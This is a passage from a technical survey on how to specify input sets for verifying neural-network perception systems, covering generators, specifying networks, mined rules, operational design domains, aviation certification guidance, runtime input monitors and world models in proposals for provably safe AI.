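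Other methods widen the bound to allow for some difference between calibration and use. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, covers a robust version of conformal prediction that requires someone to state in advance how large the difference can be. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between a simulator's predicted motion and the real motion in every state, with a stated probability. To extend the bound from sampled states to all states, it assumes a limit on how quickly the difference can change from one state to the next. That assumption is reasonable for a robot's motion but harder to justify for images, where switching on a second lamp can change half the picture at once.

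### Could the same data have tested the network directly?

One argument against using a generator is that it adds work without adding assurance. Anyone who validates a generator needs real images with known states, and could run the network on those images instead. If a steering network passed on 10,000 randomly chosen real images, this alone would show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.03% of such images. Validating the generator on the same images would leave a similar uncertainty about what it omits, and any proof that relies on the generator would be subject to that uncertainty.

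The best evidence for the opposite answer is a comparison in *Bridging Dimensions*. Geng and colleagues gave the same data to a purely statistical test of the image-based controller and to their combination of proof and bound. The table shows how many of the truly safe groups of starting points each method could certify at the 95% level. The last two columns differ in whether the bound is on the distance between the two paths or on the difference between the two controllers' actions:

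| System | Testing alone | Proof, bound on paths | Proof, bound on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Car on a hill | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

With the bound on paths, the proof made better use of the same data than testing did in all three systems, probably because it also uses the known equations of motion. At least 97.9% of the groups it certified were actually safe. With the bound on actions, the proof did much worse than testing on two of the systems, because loose bounds on each action add up over a run. These experiments used no generator, so they support combining proofs with data in general more than they support using generators.

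How useful a generator is also depends on the task. For a network that reads one picture at a time, the same labelled pictures can test every new version, so a generator saves little work. In a control loop, a new controller takes the aircraft to different states, so old recordings no longer show what its camera would see. A generator can supply pictures for those states, as long as those states lie within the range of its training data.

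Generators can also help find faults without being validated. When the verifier returns a state in which the network seems to fail, engineers can put the real aircraft in that state and take a picture. If the network also fails on the real picture, they have found a fault, even if the generator is poor.

These tests don't help in the two-lamp example. No picture in the engineers' collection shows both lamps bright, so a direct test would miss the failure at (0.7, 1), as the proof did. To catch it, someone would have to think to turn both lamps up, or a monitor would have to flag the picture as unfamiliar when the camera takes it.

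## Trained classifiers and learned rules as specifications

A generator specifies the input set by producing its members. Some researchers instead train a second model to recognise them. The verifier then searches all possible inputs for one that this model accepts but the network under test handles incorrectly. This approach needs no simulator, but the value of the proof depends on how accurately the second model recognises members of the set.

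### A second network that recognises stop signs

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the requirement that a car must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in front of it. They accept the circularity argument, so instead of describing stop signs in pixels they train a network g to recognise them and use it in the formula

for every image x, g(x) = "yes" implies f(x) = "decelerate",

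where f is the network under test, which turns camera images into driving commands. Developers could train g themselves or download it from a public collection. A regulator or a testing body such as Germany's TÜV could also supply it as a minimum standard.

The solver checks both networks, f and g, in a single query. It has one variable for each pixel and each neuron, and a constraint ties each neuron's value to the values in the previous layer. For a ReLU neuron with weighted input y and value v, the constraint is v = relu(y). The two networks share the pixel variables because they process the same image. Two more constraints describe a failure, in which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". If no values satisfy all the constraints, the property holds for every image. Otherwise, the pixel values in the solution are a counterexample. Xie and colleagues needed only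 small changes to the verifier Marabou, mainly to let it read several networks at once. The standard format now allows this too, as of VNN-LIB 2.0.

Their experiments use a simpler task than driving. The networks classify handwritten digits or ten types of German traffic sign, with the signs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. For the stop-sign type of property on traffic signs, f has three hidden layers of 12 neurons and g has three of 5. Three properties and five rounds of training gave 2,200 queries, each with a limit of half an hour:

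| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g recognises a class, f outputs that class | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved for all networks |
| On typical images, f is confident in its answer | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| The outputs of f and g differ by at most a small amount | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

Only 50 of the 2,200 queries ended in proofs. Xie and colleagues did not train the networks to meet the properties, and they believe the low resolution explains why the traffic-sign property held.

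The proofs may have succeeded only because g never outputs "yes", which would make the formula true for any f. They cover every array of 256 pixels, including noise, and it would be surprising if two separately trained networks never disagreed on any of them. The paper does not report how accurate the specifying networks were. Running g on labelled pictures of each sign would show whether the proofs are meaningful.

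### Inputs that mislead the specifying network

A network that recognises stop signs well in photographs may also output "yes" for some arrays of noise. The solver searches over all arrays, so it will find these noise arrays if f, the network being verified, does not brake for them.

The two-pixel camera, whose pixels always add to 1, shows how much depends on such inputs. Let g accept a picture when the score x1 − 0.7 is at least zero. This is correct for every real picture, but over the whole square the solver returns (0.7, 1), the familiar spurious counterexample. Now let g use the score

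2x1 − x2 − 1.1.

On real pictures x2 = 1 − x1, so the score equals 3x1 − 2.1, which is at least zero exactly when x1 is at least 0.7. The new g is therefore also correct for every real picture. But this time the verifier reports a proof over the whole square, because the smallest value of N on any accepted input is 0.15, at (0.55, 0). No test on real pictures could distinguish this g from the earlier one, which led to a counterexample.

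Xie and colleagues deal with noise by adding an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. It reconstructs images like those in its training data well and others badly. For an autoencoder a and a property P, the formula becomes

for every image x, ‖x − a(x)‖ ≤ ε implies P(x, f(x)).

They tested this on the digits, using the property that f is confident in its answer. Without the autoencoder, they could not find a counterexample that looked like a digit. The counterexamples they show with the autoencoder are much closer to real digits. Neider and others later repeated the experiment in *VeriFlow* with a model of how typical each image is.

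The autoencoder is also a network, so the solver can search for meaningless images that the autoencoder reconstructs well. It is harder for an input to pass this test as well, but no one has proved that only realistic images can.

### A detector attached to an Audi network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019; conference version 2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a much larger network, which Audi had developed as a backup system. It reads camera images and outputs the next point for the car to drive to and the car's orientation there. One requirement was that the network never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

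To specify "the road bends to the right", they trained a small detector on images that people had labelled. The detector doesn't read pixels. It reads the values of neurons in one of the network's last layers, and the verifier looks for values in that layer for which

the detector outputs "yes" and the remaining layers output "far left".

If no set of values in an intermediate layer can cause the failure, then no image can cause it, since every image produces some set of values in that layer. The verifier can ignore the earlier layers, which makes the proof feasible for a network that takes images with millions of pixels.

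Many combinations of neuron values never occur on a road. Cheng and colleagues therefore limited the proof to values between the smallest and largest that each neuron took over the training images. Sometimes they also limited the difference between neighbouring neurons in the same way. The images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and lanes. A monitor in the car must warn when a value leaves its range, because the proof then no longer applies.

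With these limits, they proved that the network never suggests far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, which is a more likely mistake, and they suspect the network itself is at fault. For some other conditions, they could not build a working detector. Detectors for traffic in the neighbouring lane did about as well as chance, probably because the last layers keep only the information needed to choose a path.

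The proof assumes a perfect detector. If the detector can miss bends, Cheng and colleagues weaken the claim to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all images that show a right-hand bend the detector misses. This probability can make the guarantee sound stronger than it is. If 5% of images show such a bend and the detector misses a fifth of them, γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, but the proof doesn't cover a fifth of the images with bends.

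### Concepts stated in words

Training a detector requires labelled images for every new condition. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP turns images and text into lists of 512 numbers, which are more similar when the text fits the image better. A user can therefore define a concept such as "metallic" by writing a few captions that mention it.

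Their specifications compare two concepts. For example,

f(x) = "truck" implies wheels(x) > ears(x),

where wheels(x) and ears(x) measure how well captions about wheels and ears fit the image. The rule tests whether the network chose "truck" for a sensible reason. It doesn't test whether the answer is right, since a network that mistakes a car for a truck can satisfy it.

Mangal and colleagues tested ResNet18, an image classifier, trained to distinguish ten classes. Verifying it together with CLIP's image model would have been far too slow, so they fitted a linear formula that estimates the CLIP model's output from the values in ResNet18's last hidden layer. Only one linear layer of ResNet18 follows that hidden layer, so every condition is linear and each query takes at most a few seconds.

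Mangal and colleagues formulated 522 rules from the dataset's labels and tried to verify those that held on more than 95% of the training images. Verifying them over all possible inputs was hopeless, so they drew boxes around the hidden-layer values of real images. Each box covered all images the network assigns to a class, only the correctly classified ones, or a smaller group that shares an activation pattern. The network violated the rules less in smaller boxes. It satisfied every rule in some of the smallest, but these contained only a single point. Mangal and colleagues compare their results to local robustness and call limiting the proof to realistic inputs an open challenge.

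A follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), uses the same kind of rule for statistical analysis and for monitoring a network in use, and no longer attempts formal proofs.

### Rules mined from data

For networks that process measurements instead of images, a program can extract rules directly from labelled data. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data according to whether one input is above or below some value. Each final group of data points corresponds to a box of inputs, for which the network must output the group's most common label or, for numerical outputs, a value within one standard deviation of the group's average.

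They evaluate the rules on separate data. Precision is the share of covered data points whose true answer satisfies the rules. Recall compares the data points that satisfy the rules with those that no rule covers, and it reaches 100% when every point is covered. The results for their three practical tasks were:

| Task | Inputs | Source of rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting network throughput | 4 | People | 89.62% | 38.86% |
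| Predicting network throughput | 4 | AutoSpec | 71.89% | 99.97% |
| Detecting intrusions | 78 | AutoSpec | 99.96% | 100% |
| Choosing a radio beam | 4,096 | AutoSpec | 43.22% | 100% |

The mined rules have high recall because a decision tree divides the whole input space into boxes, so nearly every input falls into one, whether or not it could occur in practice. The handwritten rules cover only cases where throughput has been rising, falling or constant, but they are right more often. The true answer breaks a mined throughput rule for 28% of the data points, so even a perfect network would fail verification against those rules.

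Jin and colleagues also calculate a guaranteed accuracy for each rule. With 50,000 data points, the true accuracy is at most 0.547 percentage points below the measured one, with 95% confidence. But they count a rule as accurate on every data point outside its box. A rule that covers one point in a thousand is therefore at least 99.9% accurate, even if it is wrong on every point it covers. This explains how all the rules for choosing a radio beam could meet their guaranteed accuracy even though most of the points they covered violated them. The calculation also treats each rule as if it had been chosen before anyone saw the data, although it was learned from the same data.

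Rules can also come from an older program that does the same job as the network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives rules from existing algorithms, including 30 rules for networks that choose the quality of streamed video. The verifier α,β-CROWN found violations of some rules and ran out of time on others.

### From sentences to queries

Tools from 2026 let users write requirements in ordinary language. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, take a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded" and one photograph, and build a query in four steps:

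1. A language model extracts the object, "bird beak", and the operation, "occlude".
2. An object detector that accepts text descriptions draws a box around the beak.
3. The user approves or rejects the box.
4. A program writes a robustness query in which only the pixels inside the box may change.

The language models identified the object and the operation correctly in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Locating the object was harder. On photographs of birds, the detector's best setting located it correctly in 55% of cases. At least one setting was correct in 83% of cases, but someone has to choose the correct box from those the different settings produce.

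Elboher and colleagues write that users lose neither soundness nor completeness. This is true of the verifier, but the approval step matters because a wrong box gives a valid proof about the wrong part of the picture. Approval also limits the method to one photograph at a time, so the input set is again a small region around an example.

Requirements for whole systems are harder to translate. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a model to turn sentences into temporal logic, a notation for requirements such as "the alarm always follows the fault". A checker confirmed that 86% of the resulting formulas could be satisfied, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula, so more than half were satisfiable but differed from the intended requirement. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a language model may translate one reading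 of an ambiguous sentence without flagging the ambiguity, and adds checks for ambiguity, contradictions and requirements that are trivially true.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a model may propose specifications as long as correctness rests on evidence that others can check independently. A solver can provide such evidence that a network meets a formula, but the user has to judge whether the formula expresses what they meant.

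### Could the specifying model do the job itself?

All of these methods face a regress, because an unreliable specifying model needs a specification too. A proof that relies on such a model shows only that two fallible models agree. If the specifying model is reliable, the carmaker could install it instead of the network.

In AutoSpec's results for intrusion detection, the mined rules are a decision tree that is right 99.96% of the time, so there is little reason to use a network. For choosing a radio beam, the rules are wrong more often than right, so a proof that a network obeys them would count against the network.

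The second half of the objection is slightly too strong, because a proof does transfer some of g's reliability to f. If f brakes whenever g outputs "yes", then f can miss only stop signs that g also misses. If tests show that g misses at most 1% of real stop signs, then f also misses at most 1%. A carmaker with one network could establish this limit without the proof by testing f on the same pictures. The proof becomes more useful if a regulator tests g once, on data that are expensive to collect, and many manufacturers then verify their networks against g.

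One reply to the regress is that the specifying model may be too large or slow to install in a car. CLIP, for example, is much larger than ResNet18, and it classified 98.79% of the test images in Mangal and colleagues' study correctly, compared with 96.73% for ResNet18. But a model that is too slow for a car is usually also too large for a verifier, which has to bound both networks at once. Mangal and colleagues left CLIP's image model out of the proof for this reason, and Xie and colleagues used small specifying networks, with no more hidden neurons than the networks under test.

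The specifying model g may also have a simpler task than the network f. For example, it may detect right-hand bends without being able to steer a car, or find beaks without being able to name a bird's species. The work on Audi's network supports this point best, because the detector led to a useful proof even though it could not have replaced the network. The experiments on digits and traffic signs support it less, because there g still has to recognise one of the classes that f distinguishes.

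A third reply is that the two models may make independent errors. A proof means that f never misses a stop sign that g recognises. If the models' errors were independent, any misses by f would include some signs that g recognises. The proof rules those out, so f would miss no signs. In practice, networks trained on similar pictures tend to make errors on the same ones. Xie and colleagues recommend different training data, and preferably a different design, but they do not measure how much their networks' errors overlap.

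Other methods give up independence from the network being verified to make the proof easier. The detector on Audi's network reads the network's own late layers, so if the earlier layers miss a bend, the detector cannot find it. The linear formula that stands in for CLIP has the same weakness. In one example, ResNet18 mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when given the photograph, but answered "ship" when given ResNet18's values through the formula.

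Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, see less need for independence. They attach simple concept detectors to a network's hidden layers and search for small changes to an image that break a rule such as

red and octagonal implies stop sign.

They want to know whether the network's answer fits the concepts it has learned itself, so they see training separate networks as extra work. They also doubt that CLIP can reliably distinguish similar shapes, such as a circle and an octagon.

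Work by Dankworth and colleagues supports the view that disagreement between models is informative even if neither is reliable. They retrained networks on the rule-breaking images and found that this removed misleading associations better than retraining on ordinary adversarial examples, with similar gains in robustness. A violation alone doesn't show which part was wrong, since the network may have missed the stop sign or a detector may have reported red on a sign that had turned grey. People can often tell when the inputs are simple. For example, one of AutoSpec's rules found a network predicting a sharp fall in throughput after four steadily rising measurements, and an engineer can see from those five numbers alone that the prediction is suspicious.

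## Input domains in safety certification and in operation

Aviation authorities and carmakers have to decide whether a system is safe enough to use even when nobody can specify exactly which images its camera may produce. They describe the operating conditions in words instead of defining an exact input set X, and collect data from those conditions. Once the system is running, they check that the conditions still hold.

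### Operating conditions and the images they produce

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which engineers intend a system to work, such as weather, speed and type of road. The term comes from self-driving cars. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the part that contains the network.

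Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, defined both levels for a drone that looks for people on a landing site:

| Condition | Whole aircraft | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |
| Place | One airfield | Four overlapping zones on that airfield |

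The network's limits come from the available training data and from engineering judgement. Altitude matters, for example, because people cover fewer pixels when the drone is higher.

The ranges look like those for ACAS Xu, but ACAS Xu's networks receive the listed quantities as inputs, while the drone's network receives a picture of 1,280 by 960 pixels. At 30 metres, with the camera pointing straight down, that picture could show bare concrete, a crowd or somebody half hidden under a tarpaulin. In the notation of the simulator proofs, an ODD limits some of the settings s but doesn't provide the generator G. "Daylight, dry runway" also doesn't define which arrays of pixels qualify, so a verifier cannot use it as X.

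Engineers can narrow the gap by limiting where the system operates. Torens and colleagues kept the drone over one part of the airfield, where they could assume a uniform background. Beyond that area, the camera would also see trees, streets and houses. A location limit is easy to check by satellite navigation, and it excludes many images without anyone having to define them.

EASA also suggests adding parameters closer to the image, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. It acknowledges that some parameters in computer vision "will need a semantic approach for their definition", and it wants experts to check whether the list is correct and complete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define the two domains and trace them through to the network.

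### What the documents require, and their status in late 2026

EASA's current guidance is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. Under it, applicants should define the parameters of the ODD, collect data that match it and show that the data are complete and representative. They should also set requirements for monitoring the ODD and detecting inputs unlike the training data. EASA will at first reject networks in components at the two highest assurance levels, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Its stated reason is that there are not yet ways to meet some of the hardest objectives.

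EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with no person present. The rules themselves are also at the proposal stage. EASA published a first notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to an overview it prepared for a September conference (EASA, 2026). The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, but the September overview lists only the first.

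The industry standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are writing, ARP6983/ED-324, is late. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and that same month SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The page of EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The delay directly affects ODDs because EASA expects industry standards to define their parameters.

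In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full international standard. It treats a dataset as a product with its own life cycle, from requirements and design through verification to maintenance, and also covers safety measures during operation.

### Datasets as part of the specification

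*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), from a group of French aerospace, rail and car companies, explains that data have to fill in for a definition because each definition uses another word that needs defining. Its example is "pedestrian", which a dictionary defines as "a person going on foot". That leaves out people in wheelchairs, so the paper replaces "pedestrian" with "person", but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which is no clearer.

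They point out that every non-mathematical definition has this problem, and that it is worst where machine learning is most useful, because the words of the requirement are then furthest from the data the system receives. They conclude that the training dataset must count as part of the specification. It should therefore meet the usual standards for requirements, such as correctness, completeness and consistency, and represent the real environment.

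This rule is sensible for managing a project, since it makes somebody responsible for checking the data as carefully as the written requirements. But it doesn't produce an input set because, as Salay and Czarnecki argued, a finite set of examples cannot replace a specification. Delseny and colleagues see a related danger in training, which can introduce behaviour that nobody asked for. They list as an open problem how to find such behaviour and decide whether to accept it.

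Representativeness is also hard to establish. A sample represents a population if it has the same key characteristics in similar proportions. Delseny and colleagues note that nobody can demonstrate this when the distribution of the population is unknown, as it normally is for street scenes. In practice, engineers compare the dataset with the ODD, for instance by dividing the conditions into groups and sampling from each. But the ODD is a description in words, so engineers can use it to detect only the absence of things somebody thought to list, which might include night-time pictures but not wheelchairs.

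### Counting the conditions that the data cover

EASA wants the test data to cover the whole ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn this into a number. They divide the range of each parameter into bins, form all combinations of bins, and remove those that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. The coverage is then

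coverage = combinations that contain at least one data point / combinations that remain,

and it has to equal 1. If it doesn't, the method lists the missing combinations, and engineers run new scenarios to fill them.

They applied the method to VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Relative altitude has 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed has 32, and the time to closest approach has 60. That makes 6.1 million combinations, about three times the 1.97 million recorded states they had.

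The laws of motion rule out many of these. Each aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so the vertical gap between two aircraft can shrink by at most 107 feet per second. Five seconds before the closest approach, a gap of 1,500 feet can shrink by only about 530 feet, so the encounter is harmless whatever the network advises. Removing such cases eliminated about 60% of the space to be covered.

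One data point per combination is weak evidence, and Stefani and colleagues say that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. For VerticalCAS, a verifier could prove a property over an entire combination, because each one is a box of network inputs measuring 30 feet by 200 feet per minute by 200 feet per minute by one second. For the drone, a combination such as "30 to 31 metres, 4 to 5 metres per second, camera vertical" is a box of conditions rather than network inputs, and a single photograph of empty concrete taken under those conditions would count as covering it.

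### The component-life estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace (2023) studied a more favourable case in *ForMuLA*, a report on using formal methods to certify neural networks. In this case, the network estimates how much longer a mechanical component, such as a bearing, will last. Its inputs are condition indicators, numbers computed from sensor signals such as vibration, recorded at successive points in time. Collins submitted the same estimator to the verification competition.

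The engineers could state three kinds of property formally:

- **Stability.** If a few indicators change by a limited percentage, the estimate changes by no more than a set amount.
- **Monotonicity.** If indicators of damage rise, the estimated remaining life must not rise.
- **Expected ranges.** If the indicators lie within given limits, the estimate lies within given limits too.

All three are partial specifications based on what engineers know about wear, and none requires a formula for the correct estimate. Only the expected ranges would catch a network that always reported 500 hours. The maintenance crew cares most about accuracy, but no formal property expresses it, because nobody knows a bearing's remaining life until it fails.

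The report also proposes checking whether enough examples fall into each part of the ODD. Stefani and colleagues object that the check is demonstrated only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and that the result is judged by looking at the distribution. The report also doesn't specify how finely to divide the domain. An industrial team with numerical inputs and physical knowledge could formalise several properties of the output, but still relied on judgement to check the inputs.

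### Using human performance to set the range of distortions

Verifiers' limits often determine the radius of a norm ball. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Marsso, Czarnecki and colleagues (2022) propose measuring the radius instead. Under their rule, a change to an image that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the network's either.

Hu and colleagues applied eight kinds of distortion to photographs, at varying strengths, and asked about 2,000 people to recognise what the pictures showed. This measured how much visible change people tolerate before their performance drops. Within that range, the researchers set two types of requirement for a network. The first is that its accuracy must not drop either. The second is that its answers must stay the same as on the undistorted pictures, which can be tested without knowing the correct labels. They tested 13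 image classifiers against these requirements and found weaknesses that other methods had missed.

This is a better reason for a limit than the capacity of a verifier, and the range can be far wider than one or two brightness steps. Their checks use samples of distorted images, but some of the requirements could also become queries for a verifier. If T(x, c) is the photograph x with blur of strength c, and people tolerate blur up to c*, the query is

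for every c from 0 to c*, f(T(x, c)) = f(x).

T is a hand-written generator with one parameter, but the set, like a norm ball, consists of variations of one photograph. The experiment determines how far the variations should extend but doesn't show which photographs of pedestrians are missing. Human performance may also be too low a standard for a car that could see better than its driver.

### Checking inputs while the system runs

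A run-time monitor watches a system in use and decides whether to trust its output. To carry a proof over to operation, the monitor has to satisfy

if the monitor accepts x, then x is in X.

A monitor can check whether an input is in the verified domain with a few comparisons if the domain is a set of numerical ranges. Norm balls are nearly as easy, because the monitor can measure the distance to the closest example, but with a radius of 0.2 it would reject every MNIST test image. Checking an activation pattern requires only running the network. Checking a generator's domain is hard, because the monitor would have to find a generator input that produces what the network received, and an exact match will almost never exist. Cheng and colleagues' monitor for the Audi network is unusual because it checks the same neuron ranges that the proof assumed.

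Most monitors check something looser, such as whether the conditions and the picture resemble those in training. The drone of Torens and colleagues has one of each kind. The first compares altitude, speed, camera angle and position with the ODD. To get the height above ground, it subtracts the terrain height on a map from the altitude reported by satellite navigation. The second computes the picture's brightness, its colour saturation, the share of its pixels that lie on edges, and its entropy,

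H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i. A uniform picture has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. A safety switch accepts the network's detections only if neither monitor objects.

Checking each quantity separately can miss unusual combinations, so the second monitor also uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average after allowing for how the quantities vary together. In the example of the two lamps that always dimmed in opposite directions, suppose that x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the engineers' pictures, and that x2 equals 1 − x1 up to errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. When both lamps are turned up, the camera takes the picture (0.7, 1). Each pixel is within its usual range, and in ordinary distance this picture is 0.54 from the average, slightly closer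 than the normal picture (0.9, 0.1). Its Mahalanobis distance, however, is about 35, compared with 1.4 for the normal picture. A monitor with any reasonable cutoff would reject it and catch the failure that both the proof and the test on recorded pictures missed.

The same monitor would reject (1, 0.8), on which the network gives the right answer. Torens and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which a stricter cutoff should improve the results on accepted pictures but leaves the drone without a detector more often. A drone can abort its landing and hover, but a car on a motorway has fewer safe alternatives.

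In October 2022 they flew the drone twelve times, all but once over mannequins, and recorded 6,993 pictures. On some flights they deliberately left the ODD, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. On the last flight, they put adhesive tape over the lens to blur the picture. They conclude that monitoring the ODD can improve both the detector's performance and the safety of the operation.

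However, these four numbers leave out most of what a picture shows. Brightness, saturation and entropy don't depend on where the pixels are, so a good photograph with all its pixels shuffled into noise would pass those three checks and fail only the one on the number of edges. A person's unusual posture might not change any of the four numbers.

Delseny and colleagues include failing sensors and deliberately corrupted data among the inputs that a certified system has to detect. After such a fault, an array of noise is a real input. For monitors, it is therefore too narrow to hold, as Cordeiro and colleagues do, that a network's output on unreal inputs doesn't matter.

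### Why unfamiliar inputs are hard to recognise

A more sophisticated monitor would use a probability model of the training pictures and reject any picture to which the model assigns a low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) shows how this can fail. Its models were trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show animals and vehicles. They assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they had been trained on, and the monitor would therefore have accepted the house numbers.

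A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a picture consists of 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of its probability density is

−½ (x1² + x2² + … + x3072²).

For a typical picture, the squares add up to about 3,072, which gives a score of −1,536. The picture in which every value is 0 scores 0, so its density is about 10^667 times higher. But a random draw would practically never look like it, because the sum of squares rarely differs from 3,072 by more than a few hundred. Nalisnick and colleagues explain their result similarly, noting that the house-number pictures vary less than the CIFAR-10 pictures and lie around a similar average.

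Rejecting pictures whose likelihood is unusually high, as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low, is an obvious but incomplete fix. It excludes the picture of zeros but not the equally flat picture in which every value is 1, whose squares add up to exactly 3,072. The problem could also affect proofs that define X by likelihood, as *VeriFlow* does for small digits, because the most likely pictures in this example include the picture of zeros.

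In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) asked whether any method could solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. In their setting, an algorithm trains only on familiar examples and must later separate them from unfamiliar ones. The problem is learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its family of models can achieve as the training set grows, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are.

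They proved that this is impossible in general. One obstacle is overlap, where the same picture can come from either source. The best decision then depends on how common that picture is among unfamiliar inputs, and the training data contain no information about that. Even without overlap, learning can fail if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of models is too limited.

They also proved that detection is learnable under certain restrictions, for example if there are finitely many possible inputs, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the models can draw almost any boundary. Digital images meet the first condition. But an algorithm could then succeed by memorising every familiar picture and rejecting all others, and Guth and colleagues' estimate implies that there are far too many photographs to memorise. Useful detectors are still possible under these theorems,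 but they need assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and somebody has to justify those assumptions for each application.

More recent work has questioned the most common alternative, which uses the classifier's own confidence or internal features. Yucen Li, Lu, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained to separate cats from dogs learns only what distinguishes the two. It may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has some of those features, and it may be unsure about an ordinary picture of an animal that looks like both. They find that larger models and more data do not remove this problem. The drone's monitors avoid it because they measure the flight conditions and the picture directly rather than the detector's confidence, but they can react only to changes in the few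 quantities that the engineers chose to measure.

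## World models in proposals for provably safe AI

The drone's engineers could restrict it to one part of an airfield. Some researchers want guarantees for AI systems with a much wider scope, such as household robots, medical advisers and agents that manage data centres. Nobody can list every situation such a system might face, so these researchers propose to prove its safety relative to a mathematical model of the world.

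Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the general framework. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

- A **world model** describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either with a proof or with a bound on the probability of failure.

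They argue that testing alone cannot provide such guarantees. For example, ChatGPT underwent several months of detailed evaluation before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

### From an input set to a world model

An input set is a simple kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates a program from one language into another. The world model there consists of the constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

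For the taxiing aircraft, the world model is the image generator together with the equations of motion. A more general system needs the equivalent of both for everything it might perceive or cause. Let G(s) be the set of observations that are possible in state s, and W(s, a) the set of states that can follow if the system takes action a. The guarantee for one step is then

for every s in S, every x in G(s) and every s′ in W(s, f(x)), s′ is acceptable.

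The verifier must extend this over every step the guarantee is meant to cover. If G or W omits something that can happen, the system may cause harm even if the proof is valid, just as it may when a generator omits real images. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to include all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more outcomes than can actually happen.

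They also expect a world model to be simpler than the system it is used to check. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. This resembles the difference between drawing a scene and recognising one. It is a reasonable answer to the circularity argument, but people invented the rules of chess and know them exactly, whereas they would have to discover the rules that determine what a street camera can record.

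### How much assurance a world model provides

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if somebody succeeded in building it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned model of causes and effects, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
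| 3 | Models of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

Specifications have a similar scale from 0 to 7, where a level 7 specification encodes everything people might want in every context. Verifiers range from 0 to 10. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a level 10 verifier also gives a proof short enough for people to read. By these definitions, the proofs about the taxiing aircraft combine a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model, so a better verifier would add little.

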